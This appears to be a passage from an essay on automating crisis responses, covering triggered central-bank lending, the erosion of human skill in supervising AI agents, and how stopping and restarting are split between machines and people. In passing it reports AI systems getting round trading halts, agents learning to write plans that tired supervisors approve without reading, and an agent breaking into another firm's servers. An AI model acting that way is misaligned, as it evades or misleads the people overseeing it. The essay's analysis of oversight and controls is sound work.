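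Danielsson and Uthemann propose "triggered facilities", which would lend automatically when market indicators reached set levels. Banks, and possibly other large financial firms, would receive cash or securities. The central bank would decide in advance which assets to accept as collateral for the loans. It would also set the haircut, which is the gap between an asset's value and the amount lent against it.

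They argue that requiring a person to approve each intervention "may even be counterproductive". If AI systems predict that the central bank will respond slowly, they have more reason to run. If the central bank promises to step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, they have no reason to adopt a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. The promise could therefore prevent some runs before the central bank lent anything.

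### The case against automatic lending

A predictable rescue can encourage firms to take more risk. Suppose a firm is offered a bet with a 90 percent chance of gaining $10 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $120 million. The bet would lose $3 million on average, so the firm should refuse. If the central bank's lending would stop a market collapse and limit the firm's loss to $60 million, the same bet would gain $3 million on average.

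Danielsson and Uthemann suggest collateral requirements and haircuts as safeguards, but a large haircut also weakens the promise. The bank in the earlier example owed depositors $100 million and had $20 million in cash and $90 million in loans. With a 10 percent haircut, it could borrow $81 million against the loans and still pay everyone. With a 20 percent haircut, it could borrow only $72 million, which would leave it $8 million short, and depositors would again have a reason to withdraw their money before the others.

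Traders could also exploit the trigger. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems may learn to anticipate trading halts and get round them, and a lending rule has the same weakness. If lending starts when prices have fallen by 10 percent, a trader who buys after a 9 percent fall could try to push prices down a little further, set off the lending and profit from the recovery. A secret trigger would be harder to exploit, but investors could not rely on it, so it would do less to prevent a run. Basing the trigger on the average price over several hours would make manipulation more expensive, but it would delay the loans.

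A fixed rule may also be wrong for a new kind of crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann write that "every financial crisis is unique in its specifics" and conclude that AI will be least reliable when its decisions matter most. This argument also counts against another of their proposals, in which a central bank's AI system would choose an intervention and perhaps carry it out without approval. The system would first query private firms' AI systems about how they would react, but the crisis would be unfamiliar to those systems too.

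Automatic lending is easier to defend, because a sound bank that is short of cash needs the same help whatever started the run. A bank whose assets are worth less than its debts needs something else, and a market indicator doesn't reliably show which kind of bank is in trouble. A reasonable compromise would be a small automatic loan that lasts a day or two and costs enough to discourage firms from relying on it. Officials could use that time to examine the borrower before lending more. Like the pause, such a loan would limit the harm from a false alarm and give people time to decide. Danielsson and Uthemann's case for such a facility is theoretical, and they don't test it against past crises.

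### Do people get worse at supervising?

Automating the urgent work can leave people less able to do the rest. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a system does more by itself, its operators lose skill and awareness of what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of the decline they describe happens within a single session, as the user tires of an agent's repeated permission requests and starts approving them without reading them properly. Other losses build over months, as people stop practising the work they are supposed to check. Someone who learns a job with an AI agent from the start may never acquire the skill.

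They also describe how the agents could make this worse. A tired person is more likely to approve a plan that is confidently worded and easy to skim. If developers treat each approval as a success and use it in training, they will teach the agents to write more plans like that, even though nobody intended it. The next supervisor will then find it harder to notice a problem.

The evidence is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues draw on long-standing research into automation, but they wrote a position paper and ran no new experiment. Much of the recent work they cite is about people using AI to write or program, and some of it is users' own accounts. Programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests, but this does not show that a professional supervisor misses more errors after a year in the job. It seems safer to conclude that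 people who rarely have to intervene will become slower and less accurate at it unless they practise.

Their proposed remedies include:

- People regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- Employers limit long sessions, move staff between tasks and share long-running jobs between several people.
- Supervisors record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Agents stop for explicit approval before consequential actions, while software checks the routine ones.
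- Employers reward careful review, and do not give the job to somebody who benefits when the agent's work is approved.
- Testers plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them.

Planted errors are especially useful for measuring performance because real ones may be too rare. Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 requests a week and one of them contains a dangerous mistake. Collecting 20 real mistakes would take 20 weeks, and the ones the supervisor missed might go unnoticed. If testers plant 20 harmless errors in one week and the supervisor misses five, the estimated miss rate is 25 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 49 percent, but even 9 percent might be too high for some systems. The employer could give the supervisor a break, a different task or more training.

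These remedies have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their measured results instead of their judgment. They also report early evidence that users dislike systems designed to prevent over-reliance. Having agents ask for approval works only if the requests are rare, because frequent requests will tire people out.

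One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Experience may well teach people which routine outputs to trust, but it will give them little practice with rare failures. Better displays and explanations could help, as Mitchell and colleagues partly accept, though a clear display is of little use to someone who has stopped reading it.

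Another objection is that better-trained agents will eventually need no human supervision. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that current rules still require supervision. If agents did become that reliable, failures would be even rarer, and whoever was left in charge would have even less practice handling them.

### Dividing the work

One common-sense division has people reduce fragility, choose the limits, rehearse and authorise the restart, while machines act during the cascade. This suits fast failures because people make their decisions when they have time to think. But having time does not ensure that people will act, as at Silicon Valley Bank, where 16 months was not enough.

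Pre-authorised responses can therefore help with slow problems too. For example, a regulator could decide in advance that a bank that has not fixed a serious weakness within six months must stop growing until it does. Officials would then have to justify lifting the restriction rather than agree to impose it. The rule's value would depend on whether the regulator had identified the right weakness, and many of the findings at Silicon Valley Bank had little to do with why it failed.

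OpenAI's new rule works in a similar way. Staff must pause agents after a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. A person still has to carry out the pause, and that may be fast enough for agents that take hours to do serious damage. If the agents controlled a trading router, a machine would have to pause them.

People should also be able to start a protective response early, since they may recognise danger that no sensor measures. It is harder to decide whether they should be able to cancel one. Knight Capital's staff made their problem worse by changing the software while it was still trading, which supports the nuclear rule against switching off a working safety system. But the relays in Spain and Portugal were working correctly and still did harm. That collapse took only seconds, so a cancel button would not have helped. Engineers would have had to find the mistake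 in the relays' rule beforehand, by testing it against failures it was not designed for.

That kind of testing requires people who understand the system well, and automation gives them fewer chances to learn it. Nuclear operators use simulators to make up for this. A company that uses AI agents could have staff regularly practise diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, deciding whether to stop the agents, and keeping essential work going without them.

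Restarting is generally a better task to leave to people than stopping, because the cascade is over and they have time to check whether its cause has gone. HSE says automatic trips, which shut equipment down when it passes a safe limit, should not reset themselves without adequate justification. A machine that restarts as soon as its measurements look normal may set off the same failure again. Google's engineers had a related problem in 2025, when restarting many tasks at once overloaded a database.

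Stock exchanges can justify reopening automatically because traders know the timetable and the halt is meant to be brief. A company that stops an AI agent for breaking into another firm's servers has no such reason to let it resume on a timer. But someone then has to be available to decide whether it resumes. In the earlier example, an automatic stop was worthwhile only if a person could restart the service within 40 minutes, so a company that automates the stop may need more staff on call at night.
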